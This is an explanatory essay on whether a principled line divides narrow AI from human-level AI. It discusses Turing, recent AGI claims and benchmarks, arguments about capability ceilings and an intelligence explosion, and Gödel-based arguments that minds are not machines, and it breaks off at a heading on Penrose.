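# Is there a principled line between narrow AI and human-level AI?

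## What the dispute is about

Narrow AI is software that performs well at one task or a bounded set of tasks. Human-level AI would match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Machines have equalled or beaten people at one task after another, but some researchers and philosophers hold that none of these successes leads to human-level intelligence. When a machine succeeds at something that people had taken for a sign of intelligence, sceptics tend to answer that the task did not need real intelligence. Their opponents then ask which task would need it, and why that one.

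Both sides of the dispute had stated their case by 1950. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk on computers at Princeton, and someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who was there, recalls in *Probability Theory* (2003) that von Neumann asked to hear precisely what a machine cannot do, and promised that he could then always make a machine to do it. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) summarised the sceptics' argument as the claim that machines may do everything mentioned so far, "but you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream, and he remarked that people usually offer no support for these claims.

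Von Neumann's reply has two weaknesses. A sceptic can accept that a machine could do anything described precisely enough, yet doubt that anyone could describe good judgement that precisely. Jaynes himself allows that machines cannot perform operations that people cannot describe in detail, though machine learning has since loosened this condition, because engineers can train a system on examples without writing down how the task is done. Von Neumann also offers a separate machine for each task the sceptic names. Turing pointed out that one digital computer can do the work of all these machines, but someone has to program it for each task, so it is still much less versatile than a person.

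A recent round of the argument began in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on the release as the moment when artificial general intelligence arrived, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, responded that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It argued that closed, deterministic puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity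 of the real world, as reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026).

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They say that success at eight of them would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence is general. This answers the question of which tasks would count, but a list alone is not a reason to choose those tasks over others.

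### Narrow, general and human-level

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example of narrow AI. It played chess better than any person and could do almost nothing else.

No system is generally accepted as human-level, so researchers have to work from a definition instead of an example. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, scored 57%. It did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Researchers often call such an uneven profile "jagged".

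Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system able to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Many people use it as another name for human-level AI, although there are competing definitions, including one from Hendrycks and colleagues. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that how well a system performs is separate from how widely it performs. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that early large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but far less capable than humans. They were barely articulate, yet people could ask them for an open-ended variety of things that nobody had trained them to do. As he uses the term, AGI arrived years ago, well below human level.

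### Three sceptical claims

People who doubt that machines are on their way to human level may be making any of three claims, which are easily confused.

The impossibility claim is that no machine, however it is built, will ever match the general intelligence of a person. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They write that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible, because building it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model.

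The method claim is that present methods will not reach human level, though others might. On this view, language models will fall short however much text and computing power they use. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, has taken this position. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recounts a podcast interview in which Chollet treated LLMs as a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because money went to LLMs instead of other approaches. This complaint only makes sense if some other approach could work. Chollet therefore disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith, even if all three would deny that a larger LLM will reach human level.

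The remaining claim is that "human level" has no definite meaning, because people differ and nobody has fixed the list of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes nearly the same argument. People vary in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities, so a statement that some system performs "at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point.

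Evidence against one of these claims may not affect the others. If engineers built a machine on an entirely new principle and it matched people at everything, the impossibility claim would be false, but Chollet's claim about LLMs would stand. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the claim that systems of this type could never work out an unfamiliar puzzle. They do little to weaken Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which concerns what mathematics can model, and they do not settle which people a machine has to match. If psychologists agreed on a reference population and a set of tasks, "human level" would have a definite meaning, but it would be as uncertain as before whether any machine could reach it.

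The impossibility claim implies the method claim, because if no machine can reach human level, then no machine built by present methods can. An LLM that reached human level would therefore refute both. The claim that "human level" has no definite meaning is hard to reconcile with either, since a prediction that machines will fall short of human level would then have no definite content. A sceptic who switches between these claims mid-argument can seem to have a reply to every new result, even if no single claim could survive all the results.

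### Lines of degree and lines of kind

A *dividing line* is whatever a writer says separates machine success so far from human-level intelligence. Some writers draw a line of degree, claiming that machines have too little of something, such as memory, breadth or speed of learning. Others draw a line of kind, claiming that machines are the wrong sort of thing and that more of what they already have would not help.

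Breadth of ability clearly separates narrow AI from human-level AI, but the difference is one of degree. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that sorts systems into narrow and general. It also describes an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who replaced the two categories with five levels based on how many tasks a system has mastered. A system at the top level can do every cognitive task that humans can. The five levels put narrow and human-level AI on one scale. The two categories also divide a single scale, as "short" and "tall" do for height.

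*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) supports the view that narrow AI and human-level AI differ in kind. It holds that general intelligence "is not a property of computational architecture alone" and that its requirements lie at several levels of description, none of which reduces to another. On this view, a bigger computer of the same design might meet some of the requirements perfectly and make no progress on the rest.

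It is not always obvious whether a sceptic means a difference of kind or of degree. The complaint that machines lack a person's diversity of behaviour sounds like a claim about what machines are, but Turing read it as a claim about quantity, "just a way of saying that it cannot have much storage capacity", at a time when a thousand digits of storage had until recently been a lot. Chollet's view of benchmarks involves both. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, he argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Skill and intelligence then differ in kind, since piling up skills never amounts to intelligence. But if intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, which the ARC benchmarks aim to measure, it comes in degrees, and a machine could have a little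 of it.

Whether the line is one of degree or of kind matters because each needs a different defence. Anyone who draws a line of degree has to explain why the quantity should stop growing before it reaches the human amount, while those who draw a line of kind have to explain why what machines lack matters to their performance, given how much they already do without it.

### What would make a line principled

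As a working definition, a dividing line is principled if it passes four tests:

1. It names a property that does not depend on the latest results.
2. It says why machines lack that property.
3. Ordinary people pass it.
4. It predicts a failure that someone could observe.

The first test guards against the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary this way after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots.

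The second needs a reason, and past failures are a weak one. Turing suspected that most claims that machines could never do something were generalisations from the machines people had seen, each built for a very limited purpose. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The third test rules out standards that most people would fail, such as composing a great symphony, because these would put most people on the machines' side of the line. It matters a great deal which people are used for the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, and a system could beat the sample's median on all ten while the best people in the sample still outperformed it. The phrase "ordinary people" sets the bar near the median.

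The fourth test is the most contentious. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing imagined a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning, and doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the performance as a contrivance. If Jefferson did dismiss it, no possible behaviour would count against his line, so it would fail the test, though it could still be true. Someone who thinks felt experience is the real difference between people and machines will find the test too strict, and as an account of minds it probably is. But the question here is what machines will be able to do, and a line with no consequences for that cannot help answer it.

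Two simple cases show how the tests work. One is the claim that "machines cannot do what they cannot yet do", which is true on any date and which no result could contradict. It draws the line using the latest results, so the line moves whenever a machine succeeds. It does not explain why machines fail or predict any particular failure. It also does not favour people, who cannot do many of those things either. The other is the Marcus and Brundage list, which is better because its ten tasks stay the same when a new model comes out and anyone can check the result. But the list alone does not give the reason that the second test requires.

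The other case is "no machine can decide whether every program halts". Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Suppose that somebody had written a program *H* that took any program and any input and always reported correctly whether the one would halt on the other. A second programmer could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p*, uses *H* to find out whether *p* halts when *p*'s own text is its input, and does the opposite:

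- if *H* reports that *p* halts, *D* runs forever;
- if *H* reports that *p* runs forever, *D* halts.

When *D* runs on its own text, it runs forever if *H* reports that it halts, and halts if *H* reports that it runs forever. *H* is wrong either way, so no program can correctly judge halting in every case, though for many programs halting is easy to judge.

This line passes three of the tests. It is a theorem, so no new model can overturn it. The proof gives the reason, and it also shows how to construct, for any program proposed as *H*, a case that the program will answer wrongly or not at all. The third test is harder to meet. Turing, who had proved the underlying result in the 1930s, observed that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits. A person may see the right answer where one particular machine fails, but that doesn't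 show that the person can outdo all machines at once. There is also little sign that people can solve the halting problem in general. For example, a short program can search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove for more than two centuries. The halting problem is therefore a principled limit on machines, but it separates them from people only if people can solve it.

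The answer matters for forecasting because a principled line would give forecasters a point at which to stop extrapolating from rising test scores. It matters for planning because the pursuit of AGI has, by Musser's account, already steered trillions of dollars in investment, and because different sceptical claims call for different precautions. Landgrebe and Smith think it is hyperbole to fear that mankind is building the tools of its own destruction, whereas someone who accepts only the method claim must accept that another method could later produce the machines people fear.

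## Why human level would be a strange place for machines to stop

Suppose that machines keep improving until they are about as capable as people, and then stop. That would be an odd coincidence, because the things that limit a human brain have little to do with computers. Researchers who expect machines to overtake people put this to sceptics as a challenge, which has four steps:

1. A human brain is a physical system, and it produces human-level intelligence.
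2. Evolution built that brain under limits of skull size, energy, signal speed and lifespan, and these limits helped to fix how intelligent people are.
3. Machines do not share those limits.
4. So anyone who holds that machines will get as far as human level and no further has to explain why the ceiling lies just there.

A ceiling is a level of performance that a method or a kind of system cannot pass. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares progress in AI to a railway line on which human-level intelligence is one stop and superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance away. The train, he writes, "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Whether AI can reach human level at all is a separate question, which the four steps do not settle.

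### Turing on why people expect a limit

If every machine so far has stalled at some level, the cause may lie in those machines rather than in machines in general. Turing suspected that people generalise from the limited machines they have seen, and his suspicion also applies to claims that machines have a ceiling. A sceptic who says that machines obviously lack what people have, so a ceiling needs no explanation, may be generalising in this way.

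Turing also answered some of the "arguments from various disabilities". People said that machines cannot make mistakes. He replied that an abstract computing machine cannot malfunction but can reach a false conclusion, and that a machine that generalises from experience will sometimes do so. People said that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine might help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. People also said that machines never surprise anyone. He wrote that they often surprised him, since nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of facts. These replies remove particular barriers but do not show that there are no others. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

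Turing also suspected a motive for denying that machines could think. His "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that they are impossible. Few people put it so openly, but Turing thought that it affects most who consider the question. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, because they prize the power of thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought people would most like a proof that they are necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their position.

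This would explain why someone might place the ceiling at human level rather than at the level of a bright ten-year-old, but it isn't evidence about where the ceiling is. A comforting belief can be true, and people who look forward to superhuman machines also have wishes that could bias them.

### The limits on a brain

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list of the brain's physical limits, which begins with speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. A brain can therefore perform only about a hundred sequential steps in under a second, and it compensates by doing many things in parallel. Nerve signals travel at most 120 metres a second, so a brain has to fit into about a tenth of a cubic metre for any two parts to exchange signals within ten milliseconds.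 A machine that sent its signals by light could do the same at the size of a dwarf planet.

The size of the skull and the body's energy supply limit the human brain to a little under 100 billion neurons, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. People hold four or five items in working memory, tire after a few hours of work and start to decline after a few decades. Each child must learn from scratch what its parents knew, but engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned. Sotala, who has also compared digital minds with biological ones, adds that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, which a person cannot do. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people and never sleep.

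All this supports the premise that machines do not share the brain's limits, but a machine can be free of those limits and still be stupid. When Turing compared the speeds of machines and brains in 1950, machine parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He treated this as a margin of safety and thought the real problem was finding the right program. The ratio has since grown to about ten million, yet for most of that time computers could not hold a conversation. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Size is also a poor guide to intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a person's.

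Machines have limits too, such as the cost of chips and electricity. But the challenge requires only that the limits on machines be unconnected to those that shaped the brain, so that there is no reason for both to take effect at the same level.

A further question is how far intelligence can exceed human level. Bostrom attributes the human lead over other apes to relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation, which suggests that further improvements were possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. One of his critics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, sees little reason to think that vastly superhuman machines are possible. But Chalmers reports in a second paper, *The Singularity*, that even McDermott finds it implausible that the least intelligence needed for civilisation is also the most that can exist. There is good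 reason to agree with McDermott on this. The first species on Earth able to found a civilisation presumably did so soon after it became able to, so people are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence for civilisation than near the maximum possible intelligence.

### From an existing brain to a new machine

Brains prove that a physical system can have human-level intelligence, but not that engineers can build one. Similarly, the sun proves that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but after decades of work engineers still cannot run a power station on it.

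Chalmers offers two arguments to close this gap. Both are meant to show that there will be human-level AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. He allows centuries for this, and he adds the proviso that no disaster, shortage or deliberate decision gets in the way. The argument he relies on more heavily concerns brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same behaviour:

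1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine because, like every other organ, it appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that people will be able to emulate it because a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The emulation would count as human-level AI because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside whether an emulated brain would understand or feel anything.

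Some sceptics deny that anyone could model a brain in this way. Chalmers replies that a human-level machine need not be a conventional computer. If the brain depends on some unusual physical process, engineers may be able to build a device that uses the same process. He takes a different objection more seriously, that something nonphysical helps to drive behaviour and might be impossible to copy. He sees little evidence for this but does not think the matter is entirely settled.

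The argument is weaker on timing. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate in any foreseeable period. Chalmers answered with a rough schedule: the rest of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remains, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and it is hard to see how anyone could make firmer ones. They make it reasonable to expect eventual success if research continues, but someone could expect the work to stall without making a logical error.

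His other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so engineers, who have both, should be able to do it faster. Turing proposed building a simple machine resembling a child's mind, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, and then trying a modified version. The experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. An experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could also choose a change to correct it, whereas evolution depends on a helpful mutation arising by chance. The roboticist Hans Moravec compares the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

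Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a flaw in this reasoning. Intelligence might evolve easily and appear on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. Either way, every civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that intelligence evolved, because the planets where it didn't have nobody to look back. So the fact that people evolved cannot, by itself, show that intelligence is easy to produce.

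There are two main replies. One is to look for intelligence that did not have to evolve for people to exist. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans, which is evidence that blind evolution can produce it without extraordinary luck. The other reply depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that people reasoning about their own existence should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers. There would be far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the rule favours that hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should raise confidence in human-level AI, although it remains compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

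They also calculated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron had to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Another century of growth at the usual rate would multiply that by about 10¹⁵, which would only reach the bottom of the range.

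Engineers could take many shortcuts. They would not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they could select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Because of such doubts, Chalmers later relied mainly on the argument from emulation and made the argument from evolution secondary.

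### Ceilings that have nothing to do with people

Anyone who puts the limit of machine ability at human level has to explain why it falls there. Most sceptics don't put it there, because a sceptic who thinks machines will never match people needs only a limit somewhere below human level, and that limit can vary by task. Neither Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI nor Chollet's case against LLMs treats human level as special, so the objection applies to neither. It applies to someone who accepts that machines will equal an ordinary person but insists, without giving a reason, that they will never surpass the best people.

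Early AI research hit a ceiling of this ordinary kind. Some programs looked for mathematical proofs by trying every possibility. Bostrom gives the example of a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference. To find a five-line proof, a program has to check at most 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. A fifty-line proof could require checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no supercomputer could get through. Each extra line multiplies the work by five, so a computer five times as fast can only search for proofs one line longer in the same time.

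The length of proof at which such a program gives up has no special significance, but the limit was real and well below what mathematicians can do. It applied to only one method, though, and to get past it researchers needed programs that exploit the structure of a problem to avoid hopeless paths. When the computation required grows like this, it can support the claim that a particular method will fall short, but it is much harder to use as an argument against all methods.

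Diminishing returns could have the same effect without any dramatic barrier. Suppose that one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the next gains 5%, the next 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Intelligence would keep rising, but never to more than about 21% above the starting point. A series that started well below human level would also finish below it, and one that started at human level would finish slightly above. The limit depends on the starting point and on how fast the gains shrink.

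Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its type to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He answers it with a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes in support that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. His example is Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is thin evidence, because Turing built on other people's mathematics, and we can infer little from one exceptional career about whether the thousandth improvement will be as easy to find as the tenth. Chalmers himself says that the issue is difficult and that he has no knockdown argument.

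His other, better reply is that even if machines stopped getting cleverer at around human level, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and it would hardly matter whether anyone called it more intelligent than a person. This makes it hard to defend a human-level ceiling on what machines can accomplish, even if there is one on how well they think. Greater speed and numbers would not help a machine stuck at a much lower level, because a thousand copies of a program that cannot follow an argument still cannot follow it.

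Moravec's comparison with flight can be extended. Aeroplanes passed the speed of the fastest birds long ago and kept getting faster. Airliners later settled a little below the speed of sound because drag and fuel costs rise steeply there. That limit has nothing to do with birds. If the speed of sound had been lower than the speed of a swift, airliners might still be slower than swifts.

The challenge does show that if the ceiling could lie anywhere on a long scale, it is unlikely to fall within the human range, from a human beginner to the best human. The narrower that range, the less likely this is, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. But the same reasoning gives no estimate of how likely the ceiling is to fall below the human range. Only results can inform that estimate, because when machines pass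 a given level at a task, they rule out every lower ceiling proposed for that task.

Human level would be a natural place to stop for one sort of method, copying people. A perfect emulation of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain it copies. A similar worry applies to systems that learn from human writing. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that emulation is not obviously extendible, and neither is ordinary reproduction, since parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing.

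Brain emulation gives Chalmers his best argument for reaching human level, but little help in going beyond it. He suggests that engineers could get past this limit by running emulated brains on faster hardware, linking them in large groups, altering them, or studying them until they understood intelligence well enough to build it in some other way. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible from the start, since a better algorithm or a longer run should give a better result. But for those methods, he cannot argue that engineers need only copy an existing brain.

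### Reaching human level and exceeding it

The claim that machines cannot reach human level is easy to confuse with the claim that they cannot exceed it. The first implies the second, but machines might also reach human level and be unable to exceed it. The premises of the challenge bear differently on these two possibilities.

The premise that brains are physical systems concerns whether machines can reach human-level intelligence. It counts against the view that no physical thing could be as intelligent as a person. Someone who believes that thought depends on a nonphysical mind can accept every figure about skulls and nerve signals and still deny that machines will reach that level.

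The premises about the brain's limits bear on whether a machine that has reached human level, or is assumed to have reached it, could go further. If they were false, perhaps because evolution had already brought the brain close to the best that any physical system can do, there could be a good reason for machines to match people and then stop. A sceptic who denies that machines will ever match people can consistently accept that there is plenty of room above human level.

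Machines may never spend any time at human level. Shulman and Bostrom remark that uniformly human-level performance is unlikely, except perhaps in a close emulation of a brain, because software is already superhuman in many fields. By the time a machine catches up with people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead at others. To "reach but not exceed" human level, machines would then have to give up advantages they already have. But none of this shows that their weakest abilities will improve. A machine might stay far ahead at most tasks and never catch up at the rest.

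To meet this challenge, the sceptic has to name a mechanism that stops machines and explain why it takes effect where it does. Exhaustive search is a good model, because simple multiplication was enough to work out in advance roughly where it would fail. A record of disappointed hopes doesn't identify a mechanism. Bostrom notes that forecasters have placed human-level machines about twenty years away ever since the 1940s, and he concludes only that the problem was harder than the pioneers expected. Chalmers accepts that people who predict an intelligence explosion also have to argue that no such mechanism exists, and a sceptic's failure to name one is not enough to show this.

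## Gödel's theorem as a limit on machines

A theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 might keep machines from reaching human level. It appeals to sceptics because it stays true however fast computers become. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have both used it to argue that people can do something no computer ever will.

### What the theorem states

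A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules are exact enough for a computer to check any supposed proof. A standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and mathematical induction for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a formal system *F* is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that *F* cannot prove.

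To find such a sentence, Gödel gave a number to every formula and every proof, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. Checking whether proof number *y* proves formula number *x* is then a calculation, like checking whether one number divides another. He also needed a sentence that refers to itself. A sentence can't easily contain its own number, because inserting the number changes the sentence, but it can describe how to calculate that number. Gödel started with the formula "if you replace the variable in formula number *x* by *x* itself, the result has no proof in *F*", and replaced its variable by the formula's own number. The resulting sentence, *G*, amounts to the claim that *G* has no proof in *F*.

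If *F* proved *G*, that proof would have a number, and *F* could prove by calculation that the number encodes a proof of *G*. But *G* is the statement that no such number exists, so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore does not prove *G*, so no such number exists and *G* is true.

*F* can carry out most of this reasoning too. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that even basic arithmetic can prove that *G* is true if and only if *F* is consistent. If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which is impossible if *F* is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

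The theorem applies to computers because logicians can turn any program that generates statements into a formal system, and any formal system into such a program. Penrose prefers a version about programs, which uses the same method as the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. Suppose a program *A* examines other programs, stops only if it has established that the one it is examining will run forever, and never makes a mistake. A programmer can then write a program that runs forever, and anyone who trusts *A* can see that it does, but *A* cannot establish this.

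### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. Written down, these are the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the machine can produce as true only what that system proves.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
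3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot. This holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an axiom. Lucas expected this reply. The improved machine has a new Gödel sentence, and so does the next one. The engineer could instead program the machine to keep adding its own Gödel sentences forever, but a finite rule would still govern what it added. A person could use that rule to find a sentence the machine still could not prove. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and he then has to find something it cannot do.

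Turing had already discussed this use of Gödel's theorem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has won only a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer it correctly. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. If a mind were a machine, it would be one particular machine, so he only had to beat whichever one his opponent named. This is a good answer, but the third step still faces Turing's other objection, that nobody has proved that people are free of such limits.

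### Knowing that a machine is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true if *F* is consistent. To conclude that *G* is true, a person also has to know that *F* is consistent. *F* can prove this conditional statement too, so the person's only advantage over *F* is knowing that *F* is consistent.

An engineer can easily give a machine the same advantage. Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, although Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it. A machine given this as an additional axiom can use it and the conditional to prove the old Gödel sentence at once. The machine then has a new Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove without the further assumption that the enlarged system is consistent. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) describes a natural sequence of such systems. Second-order arithmetic,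 which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and the sequence continues up through set theory. A person stays ahead of the machine only as long as they can tell that the next system is consistent.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a machine is consistent. Koellner's example uses the Riemann hypothesis, but Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, makes the same point. A machine could have the axioms of Peano Arithmetic plus this conjecture. If the conjecture is false, Peano Arithmetic can prove that some even number is a counterexample by checking all the smaller primes. The machine can then prove both the conjecture and its negation, so it is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the machine is consistent, assuming that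 the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true. The machine's Gödel sentence is therefore true if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is, and Lucas could not see that it was true without settling the conjecture. He could object that the machine's axioms include a claim he has no right to assert, but this would not be the weakness he claimed to find in every machine.

Lucas might say that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time could find out whether any given system is consistent. Koellner answers that someone who could do this could also determine whether any given program runs forever. No computer can do that, so anyone who starts by granting people this ability has assumed the conclusion.

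Adding the claim that a system is consistent can create a contradiction even when the system itself is consistent. Feferman gives the example of Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so is this system, because Peano Arithmetic cannot refute the extra axiom. But adding the claim that the whole system is consistent implies that Peano Arithmetic, which is part of it, is consistent too, and this contradicts the extra axiom. So a person who tries to out-argue machines by always assuming they are consistent will sometimes end up in a contradiction. They need judgement about which systems to trust, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that people have unlimited judgement of this kind.

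Lucas saw that his argument needed the machine to be consistent. He argued that a machine offered as a model of a person must be consistent if the person is, and that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system has no unprovable Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He said that people give up a contradiction when they notice it, and that they are not willing to assert every statement.

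This fairly describes people, but it could also describe a machine. A program that makes occasional mistakes need not print everything that follows logically from them. A formal system containing all those consequences would be inconsistent, so Gödel's theorem would set no limit on it, but the program itself could be as selective as a person. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, stresses that this makes any application of the theorem to people fragile, because one contradiction among a huge number of statements makes it inapplicable. Human errors are common and sometimes enormous. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants gave answers that were wrong by roughly 30,000%.

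### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve. He allowed that both might be true.

Gödel's reasoning concerns an idealised mind that proves only truths. If a machine produces exactly what this mind can prove, then the machine is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot prove it. The mind can't prove the sentence either, because it proves the same things as the machine. The sentence is therefore a mathematical truth permanently beyond human proof. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. He said that a machine might be equivalent to human mathematical reason, but that people could then never know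 with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

Koellner has tested this conclusion in a formal theory of truth and proof. He is deliberately generous to Lucas. The ideal mind in this theory knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem of this theory. Koellner then distinguishes three claims:

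- Some machine has exactly the same mathematical output as the mind. The logician William Reinhardt proved that this is compatible with the theory.
- The mind knows that some such machine exists. Timothy Carlson proved that this is compatible with it too.
- There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be equivalent to itself. Reinhardt proved that this leads to a contradiction.

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone who runs a raffle knows that one of the tickets will win, but not which one. Similarly, a mind might know that it was a machine without being able to know which one. Lucas needs to refute the first claim, but his kind of reasoning refutes at most the third. Reinhardt's result also shows that rewording the argument won't help, because no valid argument from these assumptions alone can rule out a machine equivalent to the mind. Lucas would need further assumptions,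 and it is not clear what they could be.

### Penrose's arguments

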